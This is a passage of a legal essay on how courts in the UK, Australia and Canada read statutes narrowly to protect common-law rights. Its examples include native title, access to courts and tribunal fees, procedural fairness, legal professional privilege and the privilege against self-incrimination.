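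Neighbours harmed by a public project are in an intermediate position, because they can sue in nuisance, the tort of unreasonably interfering with someone's enjoyment of land. Two of the cases Varuhas cites had opposite outcomes. In *Metropolitan Asylum District v Hill* (1881), a public body with a general power to build hospitals put one for smallpox patients in Hampstead. The House of Lords held that the power did not authorise a nuisance, since the statute did not require a hospital on that site. In *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981), an Act let an oil company acquire particular land in Wales for a refinery. The House of Lords held that Parliament must have meant the refinery to operate, and so had authorised any inevitable nuisance. Approval of a specific project can therefore necessarily imply authority for a nuisance where a general power does not.

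### Native title and "clear and plain intention"

Native title had no such history in Australian courts. When the High Court recognised it in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the judges also had to decide how a government could extinguish it. Justice Brennan, with two other judges agreeing, held that an exercise of power must reveal a "clear and plain intention" to extinguish native title. He drew the test from North American cases on indigenous land, and based it on how serious extinguishment is for the people who lose their land. A law that only regulates how native title holders enjoy their title does not show that intention.

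Justices Deane and Gaudron reached much the same result by applying the ordinary rule that courts need clear and unambiguous words before they conclude that a legislature meant to extinguish valuable property rights without fair compensation. On their reasoning, the test for native title is the same presumption, applied to a kind of property that the courts had been slow to recognise.

*Yanner v Eaton* (1999) shows how the test can protect native title. Murrandoo Yanner, an Aboriginal man from the Gulf country of Queensland, had harpooned two young crocodiles without a licence. A Queensland Act declared all such fauna "the property of the Crown", which appeared to extinguish any native title right to hunt it. A majority of the High Court held that "property" here meant a collection of powers to control hunting, and that those powers could exist alongside a native title right to hunt. The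 licensing scheme therefore regulated the right without ending it. A finding that a law merely regulates usually leaves an ordinary landowner without compensation, but here it meant that Yanner still had his right, and federal legislation then let him use it without the state licence.

When applied to statutes, the clear intention test for native title is hard to tell apart from the principle of legality. But the test for executive grants of land shares little more than vocabulary with that principle, because courts ask whether the rights granted are inconsistent with native title. *Western Australia v Ward* (2002) made clear that this is a comparison of legal rights, and that what officials had in mind is irrelevant. In *Fejo v Northern Territory* (1998), the Court held that a freehold grant of land near Darwin in 1882 had permanently extinguished native title there, even though the Crown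 had later got the land back. Nobody in 1882 could have confronted that loss, because Australian law would not recognise native title for another 110 years.

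## How did access to the courts and a fair hearing join the list?

People who lose their land or liberty can usually sue, but a person shut out of court cannot, and no old tort action covers that exclusion. Judges have protected access to the courts mainly by reading statutes narrowly.

In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a UK Supreme Court case, Lord Reed traced the right of access to the courts to Magna Carta, in which the king promised in 1215 not to sell, deny or delay justice. He accepted that this did not forbid court fees. His twentieth-century examples are closer to the principle of legality. In *Chester v Bateson* (1920), the court held invalid a regulation that barred certain lawsuits without a minister's consent, because only express words in an Act could authorise such a bar. In 1960 Viscount Simonds said that only clear words can stop people from asking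 the courts to determine their rights. Judges also apply this idea to clauses excluding judicial review. By the 1970s Lord Diplock was calling unimpeded access to the courts a constitutional right.

### From a prisoner's letter to a court fee

In *Raymond v Honey*, which the House of Lords decided in 1981, a prison governor had stopped a prisoner's application asking the High Court to punish the governor for contempt. Prison rules required governors to hold back such applications until the prison had investigated the complaint. Ministers had made those rules under a general power to regulate and manage prisons.

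The House held that the governor was in contempt. Lord Wilberforce reasoned that a prisoner keeps every civil right that the law has not taken away expressly or by necessary implication. He thought a power to manage prisons "quite insufficient to authorise hindrance or interference with so basic a right". Lord Bridge went further, saying that only an express enactment could remove the right, which leaves no room for necessary implication. Later judges have not always distinguished carefully between the two tests.

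The prisoner in *Raymond* could not get his application to the court until the governor released it. *Ex p Leech*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1993, concerned a lesser obstacle. A prison rule let staff read letters between prisoners and their solicitors, and stop any that were too long or otherwise objectionable. It exempted letters about proceedings already under way, but not letters about a case a prisoner was only considering. The court held that this also impeded access, since few people start a case without advice. It accepted that a power to run prisons implies some screening, but only as much as is needed to check that a letter really is legal correspondence. The rule went further than that, so the power did not authorise the interference.

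In *Witham*, the court applied this reasoning to court fees. John Witham wanted to sue for defamation, for which legal aid was not available. He lived on £58 a week of income support, a benefit for people with very low incomes. According to *New court fees denied access to justice* (1997), a law report in The Independent, a new order raised the fee for starting a claim to £120 for claims under £10,000 and to £500 for claims with no limit. The order also abolished the exemption for people on income support and the Lord Chancellor's power to waive fees for hardship. The fee for an unlimited claim was more than eight weeks of Witham's income.

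The Lord Chancellor had made the order under section 130 of the Supreme Court Act 1981, with the agreement of the Treasury and four of the most senior judges. Mr Justice Laws held it unlawful so far as it kept people like Witham out of court. Section 130 allowed the Lord Chancellor to set court fees, but nothing in it would alert a reader that he might use them to turn people away altogether. Ten days after the judgment, a minister told the Commons that the Lord Chancellor was restoring the old exemptions in the county courts and family proceedings as well (Hansard, 1997).

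### Does Laws's definition identify any rights?

Laws also tried to define the term "constitutional right". Earlier judges had called access to the courts a constitutional right, but a case note on *Regina v Lord Chancellor ex parte John Witham* quotes his complaint that "the cases do not explain what that means". He thought that, where Parliament is supreme, the term could mean only that general words cannot authorise the state to abrogate the right. The state needs a specific provision in an Act, or regulations whose parent Act specifically gives a power to abrogate it.

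Laws's definition is circular. Suppose a judge wants to know whether reputation is a constitutional right so that she can decide whether general words can take it away. Under the definition, she must first decide whether general words can take it away.

The definition explains what the label means by clearly stating the legal effect of calling a right constitutional. It becomes circular only when someone uses it to decide which rights deserve the label. A judge needs some other reason for that decision.

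Laws also compared access to justice with freedom of expression. The House of Lords had already held that the common law protects freedom of expression as well as the European Convention does, and he could not see how access to justice could be a lesser right. This argument depends on someone having justified freedom of expression's place on the list. He also said that constitutional rights are not a result of the democratic process but are "logically prior to it", which looks more like a test, though he did not say which of two things he meant. He may have meant only that the common law creates these rights without a vote, but that is true of every common-law rule, including many that Parliament displaces in general words without anyone objecting. Or he may have meant that democracy cannot work without them, which would be a real criterion, though a narrow one.

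### The debtor who could not afford to go bankrupt

Sixteen months later Laws had to decide a case that his definition could not settle. Mrs Lightfoot owed nearly £60,000 and had no significant assets. She wanted to petition for her own bankruptcy, which would have stopped her creditors from pursuing her and normally released her from her debts after three years. Debtors who petitioned had to pay a £250 deposit, which nobody could waive, towards the fees of the official receiver, the officer who investigates a bankrupt's affairs and protects the estate. Her lawyers argued that her case was the same as *Witham*, since the charge kept a poor person out of court and no Act had clearly authorised it for someone in her position.

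Laws rejected the claim, and in *Lightfoot v The Lord Chancellor* (1999) the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Laws explained that access to justice matters because people need an independent judge to settle their disputes with each other or with the state. Mrs Lightfoot had no such dispute, since she agreed that she owed the money and wanted to use a scheme that Parliament had created to relieve debtors. Parliament had put courts in charge of the scheme, but it could have chosen officials in a government department, and nobody would then have called the deposit a barrier to justice. He said that the rule of law would not be affronted if Parliament had never enacted any bankruptcy scheme.

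In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Simon Brown put more weight on what the £250 deposit was for. After *Witham*, the Lord Chancellor had allowed courts to waive their own fee for a bankruptcy petition, leaving only the deposit, which went towards the services of the official receiver or an insolvency practitioner. Simon Brown thought that presuming Parliament would not let a court fee keep a poor debtor out of the scheme was quite different from presuming that it wanted taxpayers to pay for administering her bankruptcy. He agreed that the absence of a dispute also mattered.

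The two reasons would decide some cases differently. Suppose a court needs an expert to resolve a boundary dispute, and the parties are charged for one. The charge would pay for somebody else's services, so Simon Brown's reasoning would treat it like the charge in Mrs Lightfoot's case. But it would also make it harder for two neighbours to get a judgment, which is the interest that Laws wanted to protect. Mark Elliott preferred Laws's approach in a commentary that the Court of Appeal quoted. He wrote that what matters is why a person wants access to a court, and not merely that it is a court.

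The government's barrister, the future Lord Sales, also argued that bankruptcy rules had required a deposit from debtors since 1883, when it was £5, and that Parliament must have known this when it passed the Insolvency Act 1986, which expressly lets the Lord Chancellor require deposits. Laws rejected this argument, saying that if a judge has to consult the history to find out what an Act means, the Act is not clear enough to override a constitutional right. His strictness did not affect the result, because he had already held that no such right was at stake. But his answer shows that a judge may give little weight to what Parliament probably knew, even where the practice was a century old.

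The result in *Lightfoot* is hard on debtors. Simon Brown accepted that large numbers of them were in the same position and faced a lifetime of debt. The case also shows why the definition in *Witham* is not enough. Both claimants were too poor to pay, and in both cases the Act gave a general power to charge. Laws could distinguish the cases only by asking what access to the courts is for.

### Employment tribunals and the measured fall in claims

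Employment tribunals decide claims about matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination, and most of these claims cannot be brought anywhere else. Tribunals were free to use until 29 July 2013, when the Lord Chancellor introduced fees under section 42 of the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, which lets him prescribe tribunal fees and sets no maximum.

A person claiming alone now had to pay £390 to take a simple claim to a hearing, and £1,200 for a more complex one such as discrimination or unfair dismissal. An appeal cost another £1,600. The government's lawyers could not explain to the UK Supreme Court how these figures had been chosen. Poorer claimants could apply for a reduction, but a claimant with £3,000 in savings did not qualify, however low her income, and her partner's savings usually counted as hers. A redundancy payment could therefore disqualify a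 woman who thought her employer had made her redundant because of her sex.

Before the fees came in, the government modelled two possible responses. In the worse one, claims would fall by 5% for every £100 charged, so a £390 fee would cut simple claims by about a fifth. Claims accepted by the tribunals actually fell by 66% to 70% and stayed down, and the simpler, cheaper claims fell furthest. The Ministry of Justice estimated that an improving economy would explain a fall of about 8% in single claims, and attributed a sharp and lasting fall to the fees.

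The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Underhill thought the evidence was incomplete because no individual had testified that she was unable to pay. Some or all of the missing claimants might have been able to afford the fees but preferred to spend their money on something else. The fall in claims showed that fees put people off, but it was unclear whether it also showed that fees had prevented anyone from claiming.

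The Supreme Court unanimously held that the fees were unlawful. Lord Reed's reasoning starts with the power to set fees, not their amount. Section 42 contains no words that allow the Lord Chancellor to prevent people from reaching a tribunal, and since access is a constitutional right, a general power to set fees does not let him do so. The Lord Chancellor accepted this point. The fees were therefore unlawful if they created a real risk of preventing access, whatever their purpose and whatever the order said on its face. The argument then turned to the fees' effect on people.

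Reed relied on several kinds of evidence on that question. People go to a tribunal because an employer has dismissed them or has not paid them, so a collapse in claims suggests more than a change in preference. The Ministry itself estimated that in one year about 8,000 people had cited cost as a reason for not continuing with a claim. UNISON had also worked out household budgets, including one for a single mother who earned £27,264 a year as a university secretary. On the government's own figures, she would have to give up all spending on clothes, toiletries and social life for three and a half months to pay for a complex claim. Reed held that a fee is not affordable if people can pay it only by sacrificing ordinary and reasonable spending.

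He added that a fee can prevent access even when people can afford it. No sensible person would pay £390 to claim £500 unless she was almost certain to win, get the fee back and receive the money she was awarded. A government study had found that about a third of successful claimants received nothing, even after trying to enforce the award.

The fall in claims is therefore strong evidence that people were deterred, and the evidence that they were prevented from claiming comes mostly from the budgets and the survey. Underhill's objection has some force against the statistics alone but less against all the evidence together, particularly as Reed required only a real risk that people would be shut out, not proof that a named person had been.

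Reed's second ground was that the fees intruded on access to the courts even if they kept nobody out, so the government had to show that an intrusion of that size was reasonably necessary. He doubted that it was. The government had hoped to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but after fee reductions it recovered 13%, and lower fees might have attracted enough extra claims to raise as much. The fees had not weeded out weak claims either, since a smaller proportion of claims now succeeded.

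Lord Hoffmann's explanation of the presumption does not fit the case easily. Both Houses of Parliament had debated and approved the draft Fees Order, so in a sense they had confronted the fees and accepted the political cost. Lord Reed mentioned the vote but gave it no weight in his reasoning. There are good reasons for that, because a vote to approve an order does not amend the Act under which a minister makes it, and the two Houses had approved the fees on the assumption that reductions would keep the tribunals open to people who could not pay. But if accountability were all that mattered, one would expect a debate on the actual figures to carry some weight.

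Reed also supplied what was missing from the definition in *Witham*, at least for this right. He wrote that if people cannot get to court, the laws that Parliament makes may become "a dead letter" and the election of its members "a meaningless charade". On this view, access to the courts is on the list because Parliament's own laws depend on it, so it is hard to accuse a judge who protects it of defying Parliament. The argument also explains why access to an employment tribunal counts as fundamental when a bankruptcy petition does not. An employee asks a tribunal to decide whether someone has broken a law that already protects her. Laws's remark about a scheme that never existed would not separate the two, because Parliament created both schemes and could have created neither.

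This reasoning does not explain why land or bodily integrity should be on the list. It seems to fit the right to vote at least as well, but the courts have refused to recognise one at common law.

### A hearing before the house comes down

Procedural fairness joined the list through a trespass case, *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863). Cooper, a builder, had begun building a house in London. An Act of 1855 required him to give the local board seven days' notice before he started, and allowed the board to demolish any house built without it. Cooper said he had sent a notice, but the board said it had not received one. When the house had reached the second storey, the board sent workmen late one evening to pull it down, without asking him for an explanation.

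Cooper sued for trespass, and the board relied on the Act, which did not mention a hearing. The judges held that the board should have heard him first. Chief Justice Erle saw no harm in hearing a man before demolishing his house, and several advantages. Cooper might, for instance, have explained the missing notice. Justice Byles wrote that where a statute has no positive words requiring a hearing, "the justice of the common law will supply the omission of the legislature". Because Cooper was suing for trespass, he did not have to show a separate right to a hearing. The board's defence was its power under the Act, and that defence failed because the board had not heard him.

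For part of the twentieth century, English courts imposed the duty to give a fair hearing only on bodies that resembled courts. The House of Lords ended that restriction in *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), holding that a police authority had to hear its chief constable before dismissing him. Since then, judges have required fairness in many cases where the person affected has no claim in tort and may have no right to what officials refuse them.

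The Australian case *Annetts v McCann* (1990) arose from an inquest into the deaths, in the Western Australian desert, of two teenage boys who had been working on remote cattle stations. The coroner allowed the parents of one of them, James Annetts, to have a lawyer at the inquest but would not let the lawyer make closing submissions. The High Court held that the parents were entitled to address the coroner about any finding that might reflect badly on them or their son. The interest at stake was reputation, rather than a house as in Cooper's case. Chief Justice Mason and Justices Deane and McHugh treated it as settled that the rules of natural justice, an older name for procedural fairness, apply to any statutory power to harm a person's "rights, interests or legitimate expectations". Parliament can exclude them only by "plain words of necessary intendment".

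Before *Saeed v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2010), the Australian Parliament had tried to limit the right to a hearing in clear words. Ms Saeed applied from Pakistan for a skilled worker's visa and said she had experience as a cook in a restaurant. Officials visited the restaurant, were told that no woman had worked there, and refused the visa without giving her a chance to answer. The Migration Act required officials to show adverse information to certain applicants, mostly people already in Australia, but not to people in her position. Parliament had added a section in 2002 stating that this part of the Act was an "exhaustive statement" of the hearing rule "in relation to the matters it deals with".

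The minister argued that this left nothing for the common law to add. The High Court held that the Act dealt with showing adverse information to applicants in Australia but not to applicants abroad, so the common-law duty survived for those abroad. Statements to Parliament when the section was passed suggested that the government had meant to exclude the common law more completely, but the judges said that such statements, "however clear or emphatic", could not replace a careful reading of the words that Parliament enacted. They relied expressly on the line of cases that begins with *Potter v Minahan*, so in *Saeed* fairness counted as a right on the list. The case also shows how hard it can be to draft words that remove such a right, because the drafters of 2002 knew which right they were dealing with and still did not remove it for everybody.

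In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three prisoners whom the board had turned down on the papers, without an oral hearing. One had been recalled to custody after his release, and the other two were serving life sentences and had completed their minimum terms. The board decides whether such prisoners are safe to release. The rules allowed it to hold an oral hearing but did not require one, so the court did not need to ask whether Parliament had removed any right. Lord Reed held that the board must hold an oral hearing whenever fairness requires it, given the facts and what is at stake. He also held that judges decide for themselves whether the procedure was fair, rather than only checking that the board's view was reasonable.

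Reed began with the common law before turning to the European Convention, on which the prisoners' lawyers had concentrated. He thought a hearing matters both because it helps the board reach better decisions and because people are entitled to take part in decisions that affect them so seriously. Even a prisoner with little chance of release might be entitled to a hearing.

### A right to displace or a condition of the power?

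Fairness in these cases can be described as a common-law right that exists before the statute, and that the statute must displace as it would have to displace the right to land. It can also be described as a condition that judges read into the power itself, so that an official who has not heard the person never had authority to act.

Australian judges argued for decades about whether the duty to act fairly comes from the common law or from statute. In *Kioa v West* (1985), about a Tongan family facing deportation, Justice Mason described a common-law duty that only a clear contrary intention in the statute could remove. Justice Brennan said the duty came from the statute and that judges found it there by interpretation. Both agreed that officials should have let Mr Kioa answer an allegation against him. English judges have used both descriptions. Byles's remark about supplying an omission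 sounds like Mason's view, while Lord Sumption, in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), described fairness as a limit implied into the statute.

In *Plaintiff S10/2011 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2012), four High Court judges called the choice between Mason's and Brennan's accounts a false one, and the applicants in that case would lose on either. The Migration Act gave the minister personal powers to relax its rules for individuals in the public interest, and said that he had no duty even to consider using them. No provision expressly said that he could refuse without a hearing. The Court held that he could, because a duty to hear people made little sense where the minister need not consider their requests at all. On Mason's account, the Act displaced the duty by necessary implication, while on Brennan's, the powers were never subject to a condition that he give a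 hearing.

The choice of description does matter when a power does not come from statute. In 1984 the UK government used a power derived from the royal prerogative to ban trade unions at GCHQ, its communications intelligence centre. The House of Lords held that the government would have had to consult the staff first if national security had not justified acting without warning. A theory based only on statutory interpretation cannot explain that duty, because there was no Act in which Parliament could be presumed to have included it.

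It also affects how a lawyer argues about the statute's own procedures. In a trespass case the court knows what the right is and asks whether the Act authorises the entry, but in a fairness case the Act helps to determine the duty itself. If an Act gives a person a full appeal, a judge may decide that fairness requires only a short letter and a chance to reply at the earlier stage. The Act has not then excluded the duty, so it would be a mistake to look for clear words of exclusion. In practice judges often run the two inquiries together, and most cases would have the same result under either description.

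## How far do the two privileges against compelled disclosure reach?

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. Judges first developed both this privilege and the privilege against self-incrimination as reasons for a witness to refuse to answer in court. A tax office or crime commission can demand answers outside court, so later judges had to decide whether the privileges apply there too, and how clearly a statute must be worded to remove them.

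### From the witness box to the search warrant

Historians disagree about the origin of legal professional privilege. William Holdsworth and John Wigmore traced it to a statute of 1562–63 that forced witnesses to testify, while later writers think it developed more gradually. But according to the High Court of Australia in *Glencore International AG v Commissioner of Taxation* (2019), nobody seems to dispute that it was a response to the state's power to make people reveal communications between lawyer and client. Under the privilege, a witness could decline to answer, and a lawyer who withheld a document was not in contempt of court.

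If the privilege is only a rule of evidence, it applies only where someone is giving evidence. A police officer who seizes a solicitor's files is not taking evidence from anyone. On this view, a search power does not interfere with the privilege, and a court has no reason to look for clear words.

The High Court had taken roughly this view less than a year before *Baker v Campbell* (1983). In that case, federal police had a warrant to search a law firm for documents about a scheme to reduce sales tax. This time four of the seven judges held that the general search power in the Crimes Act did not extend to privileged documents. Justice Wilson, who had been in the earlier majority, changed his mind. The privilege exists so that clients will tell their lawyers everything, and a client who fears that the state can obtain the file will hold things back. It makes little difference to the client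 whether the file is disclosed in court or seized by police.

Two of the dissenters in *Baker*, Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Brennan, accepted that the privilege was fundamental but did not think it applied to a search under a warrant. The High Court later cited them, along with two other judges in the case, for the view that the privilege is fundamental.

In *Daniels Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2002), the High Court held that legal professional privilege survived a statutory power to demand documents. The Trade Practices Act gave this power to the Commission, which enforces competition law. The Act expressly barred people from refusing on the ground of self-incrimination but did not mention legal professional privilege. According to Chen (2018), in *The French Court and the Principle of Legality*, Justice McHugh asked whether the power would become useless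 if people could withhold their lawyers' advice and decided that it would not. The express removal of one privilege also made it harder to argue that Parliament had removed the other without mentioning it.

The House of Lords reached the same result for tax inspectors in *Morgan Grenfell* (2002). An inspector had required the bank to hand over documents about a tax-saving scheme that it marketed, including its lawyers' advice. Lord Hoffmann called the privilege "a fundamental human right long established in the common law" and held that a general power to demand documents did not override it. The Revenue pointed out that the Taxes Management Act expressly protected privileged papers held by a lawyer, which might suggest that papers held by a client were not protected. The judges did not think this showed an intention to expose clients' papers.

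In the same case Lord Hobhouse said that a statute includes a power by necessary implication only if its express words show that it must. It is not enough that the power would have been sensible to include, or that Parliament would probably have included it if anyone had thought of it. He called necessary implication "a matter of express language and logic not interpretation". That phrase goes too far, since working out what a text must include is interpretation on any ordinary account. But his test does rule out the argument officials are most likely to have, that Parliament would surely have agreed with them.

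### A phrase in an Alberta statute

The Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar presumption in *Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner) v University of Calgary* (2016). A former employee who was suing the university asked for records about herself under the province's freedom of information Act. The university withheld some of them, claiming solicitor-client privilege, the Canadian name for the same protection. The Commissioner's delegate ordered the university to produce the withheld records so that the Commissioner's office could check the claim. The Act required public bodies to give the Commissioner records despite "any privilege of the law of evidence".

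Justice Côté, writing for the majority, held that those words were not clear enough to cover a lawyer's advice, although most readers would take them to. Solicitor-client privilege had begun as a rule of evidence, but the courts had since made it a substantive right that also applies outside court, so a phrase about the law of evidence did not plainly include it. Another section of the Act mentioned the privilege by name, which showed that the drafters knew how to refer to it. Justice Cromwell thought the phrase did cover the privilege, but he agreed for other reasons that the order could not stand.

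Judges widened the privilege by ceasing to think of it as a rule of evidence, and Alberta's legislature then, oddly, failed to override it because its Act used the older description. The drafters could have known of the change, because the Supreme Court had described the privilege as substantive in 1982, over a decade before the Act. But a competent lawyer might well have thought their phrase sufficient. The case is a fair illustration of Meagher's worry about notice, since the drafters had notice of the privilege but perhaps not of how the courts would classify it.

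### Stolen papers and the meaning of "right"

Companies in the Glencore group tried to use the privilege as a ground for suing. Appleby, a Bermuda law firm, had advised them on restructuring the group's Australian companies. Somebody stole documents related to this advice from the firm's electronic files and gave them to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and they became part of the leak known as the Paradise Papers. The Australian Taxation Office obtained copies. When the office refused to return the documents and promise not to use them, the companies asked the High Court for an injunction.

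Both sides accepted that the documents were privileged. The tax officials argued that Glencore still had no legal ground for an injunction, and all seven judges agreed. They described the privilege as "only an immunity" from powers that would otherwise compel disclosure.

They cited Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who in 1913 and 1917 separated the different things that lawyers call rights. Unlike a claim-right, which the holder can enforce by suing, an immunity means only that someone else lacks the power to change the holder's legal position. A notice from the tax office normally requires the recipient to hand over papers, but not privileged ones. Here the tax office already had the documents and was not trying to compel anyone to produce them, so the immunity did not apply.

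Glencore replied that it was unsound to call the privilege fundamental and then leave clients with only the law of confidentiality when someone steals their papers. The judges answered that the immunity from disclosure already reflected a balance between the need for frank legal advice and the courts' need for evidence. They would not turn it into "an ill-defined cause of action" against anyone who held the documents. An injunction would also have forced officials to tax the companies on a basis they might know to be false.

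Clients still have some protection after a theft, because courts can restrain people from misusing confidential information. The judges discussed a Singapore case in which the court protected privileged emails even though hackers had already put them online. The person who wanted to use those emails had searched through a mass of hacked material to find them, and must have known that they were confidential. Glencore had not sued for breach of confidence, and the judges thought such a claim might have been difficult because its documents were in the public domain.

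The decision weakens any simple link between the list of fundamental rights and the right to sue. An owner can sue over land, but nobody can sue on legal professional privilege alone, although it appears on four of the five Australian lists. In *Daniels*, four judges applying the principle of legality called the privilege "an important common law right or, perhaps more accurately, an important common law immunity", and calling it an immunity did not change the result. Under the principle, a "right" can evidently be a protection against official power that puts no duty on anyone else. The distinction matters in practice once the protection has failed, because the holder of an immunity, unlike the holder of a claim-right, must then find some other ground to sue.

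### Who can refuse to incriminate themselves

The privilege against self-incrimination also protects against compulsion, but in Australia companies cannot claim it, as the High Court held by four to three in *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993). Any client can claim legal professional privilege, including companies such as Daniels, Morgan Grenfell and Glencore.

The Authority had charged Caltex with polluting the sea from its Sydney refinery, and demanded documents from the company to help prove the charges. The majority thought the privilege protects human beings from the abuse and indignity of being forced to condemn themselves, which a company cannot suffer. Companies also tend to have more resources than individual defendants, and their own records are often the best evidence of what they did. The dissenters, Justices Deane, Dawson and Gaudron, thought the privilege also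 helps ensure that the prosecution proves its case without help from the accused, and that a company on trial has as much interest in this as anyone.

English law has long allowed companies to claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but Australian law does not. The reasons for the two privileges help explain the Australian position. Companies need frank legal advice as much as people do, which is enough to justify giving them legal professional privilege. But if the privilege against self-incrimination exists to protect human dignity, companies have no claim to it.

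### What statutes remove and what they give back

Parliaments have often removed the privilege against self-incrimination, which critics since Jeremy Bentham have seen as an obstacle to finding the truth. The High Court of Australia's *X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013) mentions the compulsory examination of bankrupts, which goes back to the eighteenth century, and of company officers suspected of fraud. The Australian Constitution does not stop the federal Parliament from removing the privilege, because the High Court has held that it is not a necessary part of trial by jury.

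A statute that removes the privilege often limits how the compelled answer can be used. Suppose that the imaginary Food Safety Act expressly made the restaurant owner answer the inspector's question about spoiled meat. He admits that he knew, and adds that his supplier had warned him by email. Under a use immunity, the prosecution cannot put his admission in evidence against him, but it can look for the email and use that. A derivative use immunity, a concept from American law, would also bar evidence that investigators found because of his answer. Under either immunity the owner must still answer, whereas the privilege would have let him refuse. If his answer gets out, he may have to explain himself to his insurer, his employees or a newspaper.

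In *Hamilton v Oades* (1989), a liquidator wanted to question Oades about a failed company while he was facing criminal charges. The companies legislation expressly required him to answer incriminating questions. If he objected, it barred the use of his answers against him, but not the use of evidence found through them. The New South Wales Court of Appeal had ordered further protection. A majority of the High Court held that judges should not add a general protection that the legislature had left out when it removed the privilege. According to *X7*, a judge can still disallow questions that would amount to an abuse of process.

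Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 does not mention the privilege against self-incrimination, but in *Beghal v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2015) a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament had removed it by necessary implication. The schedule lets officers at ports question travellers to find out whether they appear to be terrorists, and makes it an offence to refuse to answer. Police questioned Sylvie Beghal under it at East Midlands Airport when she flew in after visiting her husband, whom the French authorities were holding over terrorist offences. She refused to answer most of the questions and was convicted. The majority reasoned that the power would be largely useless if a terrorist could rely on the privilege to stay silent.

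This conclusion is reasonable, though perhaps not as inevitable as Lord Hobhouse's test demands. Even if the privilege had applied, officers could have compelled answers from travellers with nothing to hide, and from people who knew something about somebody else. But the main purpose of the power was to identify terrorists, and a terrorist's truthful answers would nearly always incriminate him. The schedule did not expressly bar the use of compelled answers at trial, so the majority relied on trial judges to exclude them. Parliament added an express bar, with some exceptions, in 2019.

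### Questions for a person already charged

In November 2010 Australian federal police arrested a man, whom the court called X7, and charged him with two drug conspiracies and conspiracy to deal with the proceeds of crime. While he was in custody, the Australian Crime Commission, which investigated serious and organised crime, summoned him to a secret examination. The examiner told him that nobody involved in his prosecution would learn what he said. On the first day X7 answered questions about the alleged offences, claiming the privilege each time so that the prosecution could not use his answers at trial. On the second day he had a lawyer with him and refused to answer. The examiner told him he would be charged with refusing, an offence that carried up to five years in prison.

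X7 accepted that the Crime Commission's Act had removed the privilege for people not facing charges, but argued that it had not clearly done so for someone awaiting trial on the same subject. The High Court held by three to two in June 2013 that the examiner could not ask X7 about the charges.

Justices Hayne and Bell, with whom Justice Kiefel agreed, put more weight on the criminal process than on the privilege itself. An accused person may say nothing and test the prosecution's evidence. If he has admitted to an examiner that the drugs were his, challenging that part of the case becomes hard or impossible, even if no prosecutor ever sees the answer. His own lawyers, for example, could not properly put forward a story they knew to be false. The two judges held that only express words or a necessary implication could change the criminal process so much. The Act allowed an examiner to summon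 "a person", which literally included X7, but no provision expressly dealt with questioning an accused person about a pending charge.

Chief Justice French and Justice Crennan, who dissented, had considerable support in the Act's text and history. The Act required examiners to keep evidence secret if publishing it might prejudice the fair trial of a person who "has been, or may be, charged". An earlier version had expressly allowed people awaiting trial to refuse to answer incriminating questions about the charges, until Parliament repealed that provision in 2001. They also distinguished *Hammond v Commonwealth* (1982), in which the High Court had stopped a royal commission from questioning a man awaiting trial. In *Hammond*, the police investigators could attend and the prosecution was to receive the transcript, whereas here the examiner had to protect the trial.

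Hayne and Bell answered that the words about a person who "has been" charged did not deal specifically with the case where that person was also the witness. That is fair, since a witness may know about someone else's pending trial. Their answer on the 2001 repeal is weaker. They said the history of legislation about another body gave little help, but French and Crennan explained that Parliament had turned the old Act into the new one when it replaced the body in 2002. The repeal is fairly good evidence that somebody had thought about witnesses awaiting trial, but the majority in effect held that such evidence cannot replace clear words.

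The Court returned to the question in October 2013. Prosecutors had charged Jason Lee and his son, Seong Won Lee, with drug and firearm offences. The High Court of Australia's note on the appeal, *Lee & Anor v New South Wales Crime Commission*, records that in June 2010 the state's Crime Commission asked for orders to examine them before the Supreme Court of New South Wales under the Criminal Assets Recovery Act. The Act lets the state confiscate the proceeds of serious crime without a conviction. It expressly barred witnesses from refusing to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but it did not expressly mention witnesses awaiting trial on the same subject. The Court held, by four to three, that the examinations could go ahead.

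The majority relied on two main differences from *X7*. The state was seeking to find and confiscate criminal profits, which it could do whether or not anyone faced charges, and the examination would take place under a court's control rather than before an official of the investigating agency. Justices Gageler and Keane, who had not sat in *X7*, accepted that the presumption protects "systemic values" as well as rights, but said it gives little help when a statute sets out to curtail what the presumption protects. Justices Kiefel and Bell, in dissent, answered that waiting to examine the Lees until their trial was over would not frustrate the Act. Justice Hayne, also dissenting, complained that nothing relevant had changed except "the composition of the Bench".

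The difference in purpose does not distinguish the two cases very well because, as French and Crennan said in *X7*, organised crime still needs investigating after police have charged one member of a gang. Court supervision is a better distinction, because a judge can control the questioning and protect the coming trial. But the votes suggest that Hayne was largely right. All five judges from *X7* sat in *Lee*, and each took the same side on whether the state could question an accused person. Gageler and Keane joined the two *X7* dissenters to form a majority. Chen concludes that the two decisions contradict each other, but recognises that others attribute the different results to the different statutes.

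The second Lee case, in 2014, concerned the use of earlier answers. According to Davis's *The Right to Silence*, the Commission had already examined the Lees under another Act. The Rule of Law Institute of Australia's *Lee v The Queen* dates Jason Lee's examination to December 2009, before he faced any charges, so the power to question him was not in doubt. The Commission had directed that nobody publish the evidence if doing so might prejudice a fair trial. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Lee v R; Lee v R* (2014), the evidence still reached police and prosecutors before the trial, in breach of the Act. A jury convicted both men.

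The High Court quashed the convictions and ordered a new trial. It was enough that the prosecution had been "armed with the evidence of an accused person obtained under compulsion" about the charges, which fundamentally altered the kind of trial the law required. The Lees did not have to prove that the prosecution had gained a particular advantage from the transcripts. All five judges agreed, although three had allowed the examinations in the first Lee case and the other two had dissented. The statute was meant to keep the evidence from prejudicing the trial, so protecting the Lees did not require a narrow reading of it. The case also gives some reason to doubt French and Crennan's confidence in secrecy as a safeguard, because officials had ignored a direction much like the one meant to protect X7.

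Parliament later amended the Act considered in *X7*, expressly allowing examiners from 2015 to question people about offences they had already been charged with, subject to rules on what prosecutors may see.

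## Can a freedom or a principle count when nobody can sue on it?

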